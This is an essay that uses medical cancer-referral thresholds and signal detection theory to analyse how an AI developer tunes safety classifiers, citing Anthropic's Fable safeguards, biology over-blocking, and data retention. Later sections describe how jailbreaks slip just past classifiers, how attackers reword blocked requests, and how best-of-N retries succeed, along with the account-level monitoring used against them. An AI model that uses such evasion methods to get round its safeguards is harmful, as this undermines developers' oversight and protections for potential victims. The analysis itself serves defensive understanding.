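| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 3% | 32 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 1% | 99 |

The ratio of 32 healthy people referred for every person with cancer applies only to patients whose risk is exactly 3%. GPs also refer many patients with a much higher risk, so the overall ratio is lower. At the 6.6% conversion rate that Smith and colleagues found in England, GPs referred about 14 people without cancer for each person who had it.

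The committee chose the 3% threshold first, and the ratio of 32 follows from that choice. The committee, made up of health professionals and three patient or carer members, met 17 times between 2012 and 2015. It had no strong economic studies to guide its choice. Many reports estimated the cost of extra tests, but the benefits of earlier diagnosis were much less clear, so the committee knew more about *C* than about *B*. It agreed on 3% because this would allow many more referrals without, in its view, overwhelming hospitals or greatly increasing the harm from unnecessary tests. NICE later described the approach as consensus-based and pragmatic.

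The committee did consider hospital capacity, but the formula assumes that *C* stays the same however many people GPs refer. When a clinic is full, a needless referral also delays someone else's diagnosis, so *C* rises with the number of referrals. Moore and colleagues used records of about 151,000 English patients aged 40 and over to estimate how many would qualify for urgent investigation for 11 cancers at different thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 3% to 2% would add only 8% to the number who qualify, but lowering it to 1% would add 136%, because many common symptoms carry a risk between 1% and 2%. For cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, the number would rise from 211 to 5,044, and GPs have no simple test to show which of these patients need an endoscopy (an examination with a camera on a flexible tube).

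Patients might choose a different threshold from the committee's. Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues, in *Preferences for cancer investigation*, gave 3,469 people at English general practices descriptions of symptoms with a cancer risk of 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. In the first case they read, 88% chose tests, and overall there was no strong evidence that the level of risk affected their choice. Someone who wants tests at a risk of 1% treats a missed cancer as at least 99 times as bad as a needless investigation. However, the symptoms were imaginary, and participants did not have to take time off work for the tests they chose.

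Quinlan, O'Brien and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral*, got a very different result by asking a different question. They asked 35 women in Dublin what risk of death they would accept to avoid each of 11 possible outcomes, including false alarms and cancers at various stages. They then calculated which choice best matched each woman's answers. For 25 of them, it was waiting and then returning to the GP rather than going straight to a breast clinic, even though 6% of women referred to the clinic would have cancer.

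The study was small, none of the women had symptoms, and the result depended heavily on an estimate, based on clinical experience, of how many women who came back would have cancer. When the researchers raised that estimate from 10% to 18%, only ten women were better off waiting. But the study shows why *B* depends on what happens to patients who are not referred. If the GP sees them again within a few weeks, the only benefit of referring them now is finding the cancer a few weeks sooner.

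A single threshold also hides differences between patients with the same symptom or test result. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, give the example of CA125, a blood test for ovarian cancer. Overall, 9% of women with an abnormal result have the disease, but the risk is about 1% for those whose result is only just abnormal. Among women with a slightly raised result, the risk rises from 0.6% at age 45 to 3.1% at age 70. NICE's 2026 update introduced age-based CA125 thresholds for women aged 50 and over.

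Nicholson and colleagues would go further and set a threshold for each cancer according to the cost and risks of the tests and the benefit of treatment. They also note that no one has robustly evaluated the move to 3%. Research so far has found little change in how quickly patients are diagnosed.

### The safety margin

For an AI service, *p* is the probability that a request is an attempt at misuse. *B* is the harm the developer prevents by blocking a harmful request, and *C* is the loss to the user when the developer blocks a harmless one. Blocking includes falling back to a weaker model, as Anthropic does for Fable.

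Anthropic deliberately sets a low threshold as a safety margin. It says a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. For Fable 5, it made the margin much wider than for any earlier model, accepting more false positives so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the public.

The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the point where the classifier would normally block a request. If the margin is wide enough, the extra requests that get through are probably harmless anyway.

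This second purpose has no equivalent in medicine. Attackers reword their requests when a classifier blocks them, whereas a tumour's symptoms do not depend on the threshold NICE sets. The formula assumes that the threshold does not affect *p*. A developer who expects attackers to adapt therefore has a reason to set the threshold lower than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

When Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic published a list of four categories of cybersecurity requests its classifiers were meant to block. "Dual use" means a task is useful for both attack and defence.

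| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a system to test it, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block requests until Anthropic can better restrict access to legitimate users |
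| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow requests, apart from occasional false positives |

Anthropic's reasons for the categories closely match the terms of the formula. It prohibits tasks that help attackers far more than defenders, so *B* is large compared with *C*. It admits that defenders also regularly do some of these tasks, such as testing whether they can evade security software. In the high-risk category, *p* is hard to estimate because a security tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit.

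Djulbegovic and colleagues break *B* down into the damage a disease would do without treatment and the share of that damage the treatment prevents. In AI, the share prevented by withholding an answer is close to zero if the attacker can get the same answer from another model. Anthropic accordingly wants Fable to find software flaws that many other models can find, so that defenders can repair them. A developer should therefore relax its threshold for a task as competing models catch up, even if its own model and classifier stay the same.

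Developers also have a commercial reason to keep *C* low. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). A developer that blocks too much loses customers, but if it blocks too little, most of the harm falls on the victims of an attack. NICE's committee also decided on behalf of other people, but it did not risk losing sales.

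### When almost every flag is wrong

Even an accurate classifier can produce many false positives. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier would flag about 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 99,990 | 100,980 |
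| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 100,980 flags are correct, a conversion rate of just under 1%. Catching the last ten harmful requests would hardly change this, because harmless requests are so numerous that they produce nearly all the flags. To reach a conversion rate of 3% without missing any more harmful requests, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.32%.

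A threshold can still be defensible if only about 1% of the requests it flags are harmful. At that rate, the classifier wrongly flags 101 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches, so flagging does more good than harm if the benefit of stopping one harmful request is more than 101 times the harm of wrongly flagging a harmless one. That ratio is higher than NICE's 32, but an answer from a slightly weaker model harms a user much less than a needless cancer referral harms a patient. A developer could easily justify the ratio if the harmful requests would help someone shut down a hospital's computers.

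The same flags would be a poor basis for closing accounts or calling the police, because 99 out of 100 people affected would be innocent. Checking them by hand, at two minutes each, would also take almost 3,400 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A low conversion rate is therefore easiest to defend when the response is cheap, automatic and easy to reverse. A developer can then require stronger evidence before doing anything more drastic. Nicholson and colleagues recommend a similar sequence in medicine, in which a simple test in general practice selects the patients who need an expensive or invasive one.

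The overall figure can also hide a group of requests that the classifier should have allowed. The threshold rule applies to each request, and some flagged requests look much less suspicious than others. Suppose the classifier blocks both requests for malware and questions about passwords. The harm it prevents by blocking the malware requests may outweigh the false positives among the password questions, but the developer would do better still to answer the password questions.

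### The August biology update

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the model's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but went ahead because the consequences of misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

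The update followed on 7 August. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what it blocks, and described harmless uses in much more detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it produced new training data from these rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now help users understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results and study biology, and it could help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work.

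The 85% figure measures the reduction in fallbacks, which a developer could also achieve by raising the threshold and missing more misuse. Anthropic did move the boundary, but it also reports that the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones and still generally blocks dual-use questions. If the new classifier misses no more misuse than the old one, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were false positives.

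Anthropic improved its safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September, and according to Axios, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Improvements like this can reduce the drawbacks of a low referral threshold.

The update did not open up dual-use fields such as virology, so in August Anthropic did not yet consider Fable usable for professional biology research or drug development. Harmless and harmful work in these fields can look the same. For example, scientists have to grow a dangerous virus to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Better wording in a constitution cannot resolve such cases, so Anthropic relies on verified access for professional researchers.

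### Catastrophic harm and unknown probabilities

The threshold rule gives extreme results when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose that letting a harmful request through is a million times worse than blocking a harmless one. The threshold is then about one in a million. In the illustrative example, the classifier let through 9,899,020 requests, ten of which were harmful, or slightly more than one in a million. Even these requests would be too risky on average, so the service should not answer anything. Anthropic came close to this when it blocked almost all biology questions at launch.

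Before accepting such a conclusion, a developer should check that it has not exaggerated *B*. Most people who would like to cause a pandemic could not do so even with a good answer from a chatbot. If *p* is the probability that a user has malicious intentions, *B* should be the damage from a pandemic multiplied by the small probability that the answer enables such a user to cause one. If *p* is already the probability that the answer leads to a pandemic, the developer should not multiply *B* by that small probability as well. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent and so count that outcome twice.

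*C* may also be larger than it looks. Anthropic believes AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. A student who can't get an answer about viruses can look in a textbook, but blocking a drug researcher's question might delay a treatment, so a very strict threshold can cause deaths as well as prevent them.

The probability, *p*, is harder to estimate. Hamilton could estimate the risk of lung cancer in patients who cough up blood because hundreds of patients had a confirmed diagnosis. There is no comparable group of people known to have made a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so any figure for *p* is a guess.

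In theory, the rule still works if the developer averages its guesses. Suppose it thinks the probability is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. The average is about one in 20,000, which comes almost entirely from the higher guess. If the lower guess were one in 10 billion, the average would barely change. The most pessimistic estimate that the developer takes seriously therefore largely determines the decision. People who disagree about that estimate will disagree about the threshold, and they have no data to settle the matter.

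Researchers have developed regret-based versions of the threshold model to better reflect how people actually make decisions. These may better describe a developer's fear of contributing to a disaster, but they change how outcomes are valued and do not provide the missing probability.

A developer can still use the rule in reverse, as with NICE's 3%, to find out what its decisions imply. If it blocks a type of biology request it believes is harmful once in 100,000 times, it treats one missed case as at least as bad as 99,999 wrongly blocked requests. If it also allows a type of cybersecurity request it believes is harmful once in 1,000 times, it needs to explain why the biological harm is at least 100 times worse, relative to the harm done by wrongly blocking a request. Nicholson and colleagues could criticise the 3% threshold because NICE had published it with its reasons. Anthropic has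 explained its safety margin with examples and diagrams, which show outsiders what it blocks but not how many harmless requests it is willing to block to stop a harmful one.

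## Why doctors differ in whom they refer

English GPs all work from the same national guidance on suspected cancer, but some refer far more patients than others. *Associations between general practice characteristics with use of urgent referrals* (Mendonca, Abel and colleagues, 2018) compared about 7,200 practices in 2013. The lowest tenth made fewer than 10.7 urgent referrals per 1,000 registered patients that year, and the highest tenth made more than 33.1.

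A practice that refers a lot of people may have more patients with cancer. If not, its GPs may be worse at telling who is ill, or they may need less evidence before they refer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions about ambiguous evidence, provides separate measures of these last two.

### Discrimination and criterion

The theory treats a GP's impression of each patient as a point on a scale from reassuring to alarming. Patients with cancer score higher on average than those without it, but the scores overlap because some people with cancer seem well and some others have alarming symptoms. In the simplest version, the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

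Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the GP refers. A GP who lowers the criterion catches more cancers but also sends more healthy people to hospital.

Two rates are enough to calculate both. The hit rate, *H*, is another name for the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is another name for the false-positive rate. Then

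d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its centre, so *z*(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the centre, so *z*(0.84) is about 1.

A GP who refers sick and healthy patients at the same rate has a d′ of 0, which is no better than guessing. The value *c* measures how far the criterion is from the midpoint between the two curves. It is negative for a GP who refers readily and positive for a reluctant one.

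### Two equally skilled doctors

Suppose doctors A and B each see 2,000 patients with similar symptoms, of whom 5%, or 100, have cancer.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, *H* | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| False-alarm rate, *F* | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| *z*(*F*) | −0.50 | −0.99 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Patients with cancer referred | 84 | 69 |
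| Patients without cancer referred | 589 | 304 |
| Conversion rate | 12% | 18% |

The doctors are equally good at recognising cancer, but A refers more readily. A health service that ranked them by conversion rate would put B first, even though B misses 31 cancers and A misses 16.

Whether A refers too many people depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to refer someone needlessly. A makes 300 more referrals than B and finds 15 more cancers, which is 19 needless referrals for each extra cancer found. NICE's 3% threshold allows up to 32, so by that standard A's extra referrals are worthwhile, and A is serving patients better than B despite having a lower conversion rate.

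The theory also gives the best criterion for a doctor with a given level of skill. If *b* is the base rate and *R* is the number of needless referrals that equal one missed cancer, then

best *c* = ln[(1 − *b*) / (*b* × *R*)] / d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a base rate of 5%, an *R* of 32 and a d′ of 1.49, the best *c* is about −0.35. Even doctor A is therefore slightly too reluctant to refer.

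Over the past decade or so, England as a whole has moved from B towards A. Smith and colleagues reported a falling conversion rate and a rising detection rate, which is what a looser criterion would produce.

### Testing GPs on invented patients

An individual GP sees too few cancers for anyone to measure their discrimination reliably from their own patients. For *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* (2018), Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues therefore wrote 44 vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary patients who might have lung cancer. Each patient had one or two symptoms, such as a cough, weight loss or tiredness. The researchers left out coughing up blood because they expected every GP to refer patients with that symptom at once.

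They calculated each patient's risk from age, smoking history and symptoms, using the Exeter study of lung cancer. GPs could also ask for a chest X-ray, which was normal in all but two of the vignettes. A normal X-ray roughly halves the odds of lung cancer, which would reduce a risk of 6.43% to NICE's threshold of 3%. The researchers therefore decided that a patient needed an urgent referral if the risk before the X-ray was above 6.43%. Half the patients were above that figure.

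The 216 GPs who took part urgently referred 46% of the patients who needed it and 23% of those who did not. Their average d′ was 0.77, about half that of doctors A and B. The best GP scored 1.91, and two scored below zero, perhaps because they were not paying attention or mixed up the answers. The average *c* was 0.50, so GPs were generally reluctant to refer.

The researchers had recruited equal numbers of GPs from practices with high and low conversion rates, and likewise for detection rates. GPs from practices with higher conversion rates were more reluctant to refer, but their discrimination was no better. Meechan and colleagues suggested in 2012 that a practice with high conversion and detection rates was providing good care. Kostopoulou and colleagues rejected this, because a practice can achieve a high conversion rate just by being reluctant to refer. They found no link between a practice's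 detection rate and its GPs' decisions in the study. One possible reason is that patients who go straight to an emergency department lower the detection rate, whatever their GP would have done.

The GPs' notes help explain their mistakes. Three of the five patients they missed most often were short of breath. In these cases, the GPs usually suspected a chronic lung disease and mentioned cancer only 11% of the time. By contrast, three of the five patients they most often referred needlessly had lost weight, and the GPs nearly always gave cancer as their working diagnosis.

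A year later, the team repeated the experiment with bowel cancer. Kostopoulou, Nurek and Delaney (2020), in *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, asked 252 GPs to judge 48 vignettes, half of which had a cancer risk above 3%. The researchers calculated the risks with QCancer, an online tool based on general practice records.

| | Lung cancer | Bowel cancer |
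|---|---|---|
| GPs | 216 | 252 |
| Vignettes | 44 | 48 |
| Urgent referrals among patients who needed one | 46% | 74% |
| Urgent referrals among patients who did not | 23% | 46% |
| Average d′ | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Average *c* | 0.50 | −0.29 |

The GPs discriminated about equally well in both studies but referred much more readily for bowel cancer. The researchers suggest that GPs may think bowel cancer is more common, or that early diagnosis helps patients more because bowel cancer is more treatable. The normal X-rays in the lung study may also have reassured GPs more than they should have. The second study confirmed that GPs from practices with high conversion rates were more reluctant to refer and no better at discriminating.

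Among the 165 GPs who took part in both studies, those who referred readily for one cancer tended to do so for the other (a correlation of 0.39), but their discrimination was not consistent across the two (0.01). A GP's readiness to refer therefore seems to be partly a lasting habit, whereas knowing which symptoms point to lung cancer does little to predict how well the same GP recognises bowel cancer.

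### Stress and the doctor's sex

Female GPs referred more readily than male GPs in both studies. In the bowel study, the women's average *c* was −0.40, compared with −0.17 for the men. The researchers thought anxiety might explain the difference, so they gave the GPs an eight-item questionnaire about how stressful they found uncertainty and how much they worried about bad outcomes.

Women had higher stress scores on average (30.4, compared with 26.7 for men), and GPs with higher scores referred more readily. But stress accounted for only about 10% of the difference in referral between men and women, and this could have been due to chance. The study had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and the researchers estimated they would have needed 760 GPs for an 80% chance.

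Experience made no consistent difference. In the lung study, GPs with at least 18 years in general practice had the lowest discrimination, but the bowel study found no association between experience and either measure.

### What vignettes cannot show

The imaginary patients in the vignettes had a calculated risk of cancer but no diagnosis, so the vignettes did not test whether GPs could identify people with cancer. A GP's decision counted as a mistake if it disagreed with the guideline's threshold. Referring a patient just below the threshold was therefore counted as needless, even though that patient's risk was almost the same as that of someone just above it.

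Real GPs can also ask how bad a symptom is, examine the patient and look up their history. The researchers left out such details because they had no good evidence of how these would change the risk. More information might help GPs better tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but it might also distract them. Real GPs who are undecided can also ask the patient to come back in two weeks.

The criterion is especially hard to generalise to real practice. Half the patients in the vignettes needed an urgent referral, a far higher share than in ordinary general practice, and wrong decisions harmed nobody. With real patients, GPs may also consider local waiting times. The vignettes are therefore better for comparing GPs with one another than for predicting how many patients they refer.

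The GPs' low scores do not necessarily mean they were bad at their job. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite d′ values of up to 2.9 for radiologists reading CT scans and 1.6 for experts examining cervical smears. A scan can show a tumour, but most people who are tired or have a cough do not have cancer. Even a perfect doctor would have limited ability to tell who has cancer from such weak evidence.

### How much of the variation is chance

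Some practices would look better than others by chance, even if all GPs made equally good decisions. In *Variation and statistical reliability of publicly reported primary care diagnostic activity indicators*, Abel, Saunders and colleagues (2017) estimated that chance accounted for 20% of the variation between English practices in urgent referral rates, 65% in conversion rates and 78% in detection rates.

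A practice's detection rate is less reliable than its referral rate because it is based on fewer cases. The median practice made 124 urgent referrals a year but had only 28 new cancers, 12 of which it found through urgent referral. If two or three of those 12 patients had gone to an emergency department instead, its detection rate would have dropped sharply. It would take at least five years of data for half of practices to have detection rates reliable enough to compare with other practices, and almost 17 years for nine out of ten to reach that standard.

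Most of the variation in referral rates is not due to chance. Practices at the 90th percentile referred 3.56 times as many patients, relative to their size, as practices at the 10th percentile. Removing the effect of chance lowered this ratio only to 3.46. Adjusting for patients' age and sex reduced it to 2.62.

### Patients, doctors and hospitals

Mendonca and colleagues estimated that the age, sex, ethnicity and poverty of a practice's patients explained 32% of the variation in urgent referrals that remained after removing chance. Features of the practice and its doctors explained 19%. Because the two sets of factors overlap, together they explained 41%.

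Much of the variation due to patients seems justified. After adjustment for other differences, practices in the poorest areas made 14% more urgent referrals than those in the richest, but about the same share of their referrals led to a cancer diagnosis. The extra referrals were therefore roughly in proportion to the extra cancer diagnosed.

Variation due to doctors looks more like a difference in criterion. A practice whose GPs averaged 57 years old would be expected to make 19.1 urgent referrals per 1,000 patients, compared with 24.1 if they averaged 41. Practices with older GPs also had higher conversion rates and lower detection rates, the same pattern as doctor B.

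Adjusting for differences between patients can make practices look less alike. In *Variation in the use of primary care-led investigations*, Akter, Lyratzopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied whether the GPs of 53,252 English patients with cancer had ordered tests before the diagnosis. The odds of a test were four times as high at practices near the top of the range as at those near the bottom. After adjustment for patient characteristics, including the type of cancer, the ratio rose to 5.6. Practices that ordered few tests tended to have more patients with the cancers for which GPs usually order them, which had hidden some of the variation. Because everyone in the study had cancer, it could not show whether the practices that ordered more tests also tested more healthy people.

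Hoff, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Variations in general practitioners' referrals to low-value MRI examinations in Norway*, counted scans of the head, lower back and knee, many of which don't help the patient. In 2021, the 10% of GPs with the highest rates had 82.6 scans per 1,000 patients, compared with 26.3 for the lowest 10%. The two groups' patients had almost the same burden of serious illness.

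The researchers could explain only 13–14% of the variation in the total number of scans. GPs whose consultations averaged less than 20 minutes had scan rates about 4% higher, which fits Norwegian GPs' reports that refusing a patient's request for a scan takes longer than agreeing. Salaried GPs had rates about 5% lower than those paid partly by the consultation. The researchers did not know what the scans found, so they could not tell whether the GPs with high rates were finding more disease.

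Payment does not always have the same effect. *Association between primary care physicians' practice models and referral rates to specialists* covers 9,301 doctors in Ontario and reports that those paid a fee for each service had referral rates about 28% lower than those in Family Health Teams, which bring doctors together with nurses and other staff. A doctor who earns a fee for treating a patient may prefer not to refer them, but that incentive would not discourage a Norwegian GP from ordering a scan that only a radiology department can do.

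Referral rates also vary with the local hospital. *Contribution of primary care organisation and specialist care provider to variation* (Burton, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020) found that 21% of the variation in English practices' referral rates, and 42% of the variation in their detection rates, was between local health authority areas. Where several authorities shared a hospital trust, about two-thirds of this local variation was between trusts. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the hospitals' capacity, how they applied the referral rules or local medical culture. A GP who seems reluctant to refer may have learned that the local hospital sends patients back.

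### Separating threshold from accuracy in real practices

In *Distinguishing variation in referral accuracy from referral threshold*, Burton (2017) applied similar reasoning to five years of data from 5,479 English practices. The national figures don't include a false-positive rate, so Burton estimated it by assuming that 3% of each practice's patients with suspicious symptoms had cancer.

About 37% of practices had a referral threshold clearly higher or lower than average, while 22% were clearly more or less accurate than average. Practices differed more in how readily they referred than in how well they chose whom to refer. Practices with more cancer among their patients appeared more accurate, but this may partly result from the 3% assumption, which implies that a practice with twice as many cancers also has twice as many healthy patients with symptoms. That assumption makes the practice's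 false-positive rate look lower.

Burton also calculated what would happen if every practice behaved like the fifth of practices with the highest referral rates. Out of 5,000 patients with cancer, GPs would find another 164 through urgent referral, but they would have to make 8,294 more referrals, an increase of 37%. That is about 50 needless referrals for each extra cancer, well above the 32 that NICE's threshold implies. Doctor A's extra referrals were worthwhile because A and B were good at recognising cancer. When doctors are less accurate, lowering the threshold means referring many more people without cancer for each extra cancer found.

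Reluctant practices may still have reason to change. *Use of the English urgent referral pathway for suspected cancer and mortality* reports a 7% higher death rate among cancer patients whose practices made little use of urgent referral. Patients were not randomly assigned to practices, so other differences between practices or their patients could explain this. The paper found no association between a practice's conversion rate and mortality, so it gives no support to using that rate as a measure of good care.

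### Moving a classifier's threshold or improving it

None of these researchers studied AI, but signal detection theory also applies to a safety classifier that scores each request and flags those above a threshold. Raising the threshold changes the criterion, while retraining the classifier on better examples may improve its discrimination. Both can reduce the number of flags, but with different effects on misuse.

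The invented classifier from the previous section checked 10 million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. It had a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so its d′ was 4.65. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the developer wants to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.15%.

| | Original classifier | Higher threshold | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 4.65 | 4.65 | 5.29 |
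| Harmless requests flagged | 99,990 | about 15,000 | about 15,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 990 | 954 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 46 | 10 |
| Total flags | 100,980 | about 15,950 | about 15,990 |

Both changes reduce flags by about 84%, and users would notice no difference. But the higher threshold lets through more than four times as many harmful requests. A fall in flags, like the one after Fable's biology update, therefore does not show on its own which change produced it.

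To find out, a developer can run the old and new classifiers on the same requests, which experts have already labelled harmful or harmless, and compare hit rates and false-alarm rates. This is easier than testing GPs, who make one decision about each vignette, because a developer can save a classifier's scores and see how it would have performed at every threshold. But the labelled requests have some of the same weaknesses as vignettes. Experts may label them wrongly, and real attackers may word their requests differently.

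Kostopoulou and colleagues argue that incentives and instructions can change doctors' criterion, but only better evidence can improve their discrimination. If a health service pressed GPs to refer more patients without giving them better evidence, they would make more unnecessary referrals, and if it pressed them to refer fewer, they would miss more patients who needed one. An AI company would have the same problem if it told its engineers to halve false positives by next week, because they could raise the threshold in an afternoon but might need months to collect better training data.

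When a security tester and a criminal send the same words, a classifier that uses only those words cannot tell them apart, however good its training data. Its d′ for those requests is zero, and only other evidence, such as the user's identity or earlier requests, can raise it.

The GPs' results also suggest measuring discrimination separately for each subject, because doctors who were good at judging possible lung cancer were no more likely than others to be good at judging possible bowel cancer. Similarly, a classifier that reliably recognises requests for malware may be poor at recognising dangerous questions about biological viruses, and an average across all subjects would hide this.

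## Options between treating and referring

A GP who is unsure whether to send a patient home or to hospital can see them again in a few weeks, order a cheap test, ask a specialist for written advice, or send a referral letter that the specialist may return. Each option can supply evidence missing from the first consultation, and better evidence improves a doctor's ability to distinguish patients who need referral from those who don't. A safety classifier that can only allow or block a request lacks these options, but a developer could build similar ones.

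### Waiting with a plan

Most coughs and stomach aches clear up by themselves, so a GP can learn something by waiting. Suppose 20,000 people see their GPs with the same vague symptom and 100 of them have cancer. Between one visit and the next, the symptom goes away in 70% of the patients without cancer but in only 10% of those with it. Everyone who still has the symptom comes back.

| Visit | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer | Risk of cancer |
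|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Second | 90 | 5,970 | 1.5% |
| Third | 81 | 1,791 | 4.3% |

By the third visit, the risk has passed NICE's 3% threshold without any test. But the 81 patients with cancer have waited twice without a diagnosis, and another 19 have stopped coming because their symptoms eased.

GPs use safety-netting to reduce these risks. They tell patients what to watch for and when to return, and they arrange follow-up so that it does not depend entirely on the patient's memory. *What would primary care practitioners do differently after a delayed cancer diagnosis?* draws on doctors' experience of late diagnoses and recommends active follow-up, especially for patients with common symptoms that could have many causes.

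Follow-up sometimes failed during the pandemic. One GP interviewed for *Primary care practice and cancer suspicion during the first three COVID-19 lockdowns* described patients whose scans the hospital had cancelled and who then spoke to several doctors, none of whom examined them. One of these patients turned out to have ovarian cancer. Some GPs gave safety-netting advice more carefully because they knew patients might struggle to reach them again, and some found digital tools more convenient for keeping track.

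Safety-netting seems to rest more on this kind of experience than on trials. *‘ThinkCancer!’*, a small trial of an early-diagnosis programme for whole practice teams, mentions another British trial, CasNet, which was still testing safety-netting. The health service has not waited for the result. NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2026/27* requires networks of practices to strengthen and standardise safety-netting, including with electronic tools, and to review their referrals against NICE's cancer guideline. (NHS England manages the National Health Service, or NHS, in England.)

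### Jess's Rule

Jessica Brady died of cancer in December 2020, aged 27. Her GP practice did not diagnose the disease, despite 20 appointments in the previous five months. She eventually paid to see a private specialist and died three weeks after her diagnosis. Her family campaigned for GPs to review a patient's case after the third contact about the same problem.

The government and NHS England introduced Jess's Rule on 23 September 2025. NHS England's *Implementation of Jess's Rule* (2025) sums it up as "reflect, review and rethink". At the third visit, the GP should consider what has changed or what earlier consultations missed, and examine the patient in person if those consultations were remote. If the GP is still uncertain, they should look again for warning signs, whatever the patient's age, and consider asking a colleague. They should then, if appropriate, order more tests or refer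 the patient.

The rule matters most for patients whose age makes cancer seem unlikely. The UK government's *Jessica Brady's legacy inspires new life-saving GP safety rule* (2025) cites a finding that half of people aged 16 to 24 with cancer needed at least three contacts with their practice before diagnosis, compared with one in five cancer patients of all ages. A GP may be right to think at the first visit that a young person's symptom is probably harmless, but it is a mistake to keep the same estimate if the symptom persists.

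Jess's Rule does not oblige GPs to refer anybody. *Life-saving Jess’s Rule to be advertised in every GP surgery* says the government sent posters to all 6,170 practices in England, but Londonwide LMCs' *Jess’s Rule posters sent to practices* says neither the GP contract nor the regulators require practices to follow the rule. Tanner (2025) reported in *Jess’s Rule will ‘take away GPs’ autonomy’* that some GPs still feared it would strain an overstretched system. Neither NHS England's letter nor the government's announcement estimates how many cancers the rule would find or how many referrals it would add. Many people see a GP three times about back pain or headaches and have nothing dangerous, so the number of extra referrals depends on how often GPs refer a patient after rethinking the case.

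### Judging requests together

An AI service could apply the same idea by judging a whole conversation, or everything an account has sent, instead of one message at a time. This matters because attackers can try again. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same request until one gets past the safeguards.

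Suppose a classifier judges each message separately and catches 99% of harmful requests. If an attacker sends 300 variations, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A provider that monitored the whole account would see repeated blocked requests on the same subject and could suspend the account long before the 300th attempt.

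Counting flags is not enough, because with a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest programmer who sends 10,000 requests would collect about 100 flags. Jess's Rule avoids a similar mistake by counting visits about the same symptom, so a patient with three unrelated complaints does not trigger it. A developer could likewise look for repeated attempts at the same blocked task and compare the number of flags with the number of requests.

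Patients who return to a GP usually want the GP to connect their visits. Attackers using an AI system don't want their requests connected, and they are harder to track because they can spread those requests over several accounts.

### Thirty days of records

A GP can recognise a third visit only because the practice keeps records. To connect one request with another, developers also have to store people's conversations, which may contain trade secrets, legal advice or medical details.

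Anthropic had allowed some business customers to use its models under "zero data retention", meaning it did not store their prompts or the answers. On 9 June 2026, it withdrew this option for Fable, Mythos and any later models it considers similarly capable. It began keeping prompts and answers from these models for 30 days, including when customers used them through another company's cloud service. Nothing changed for individual subscribers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

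Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

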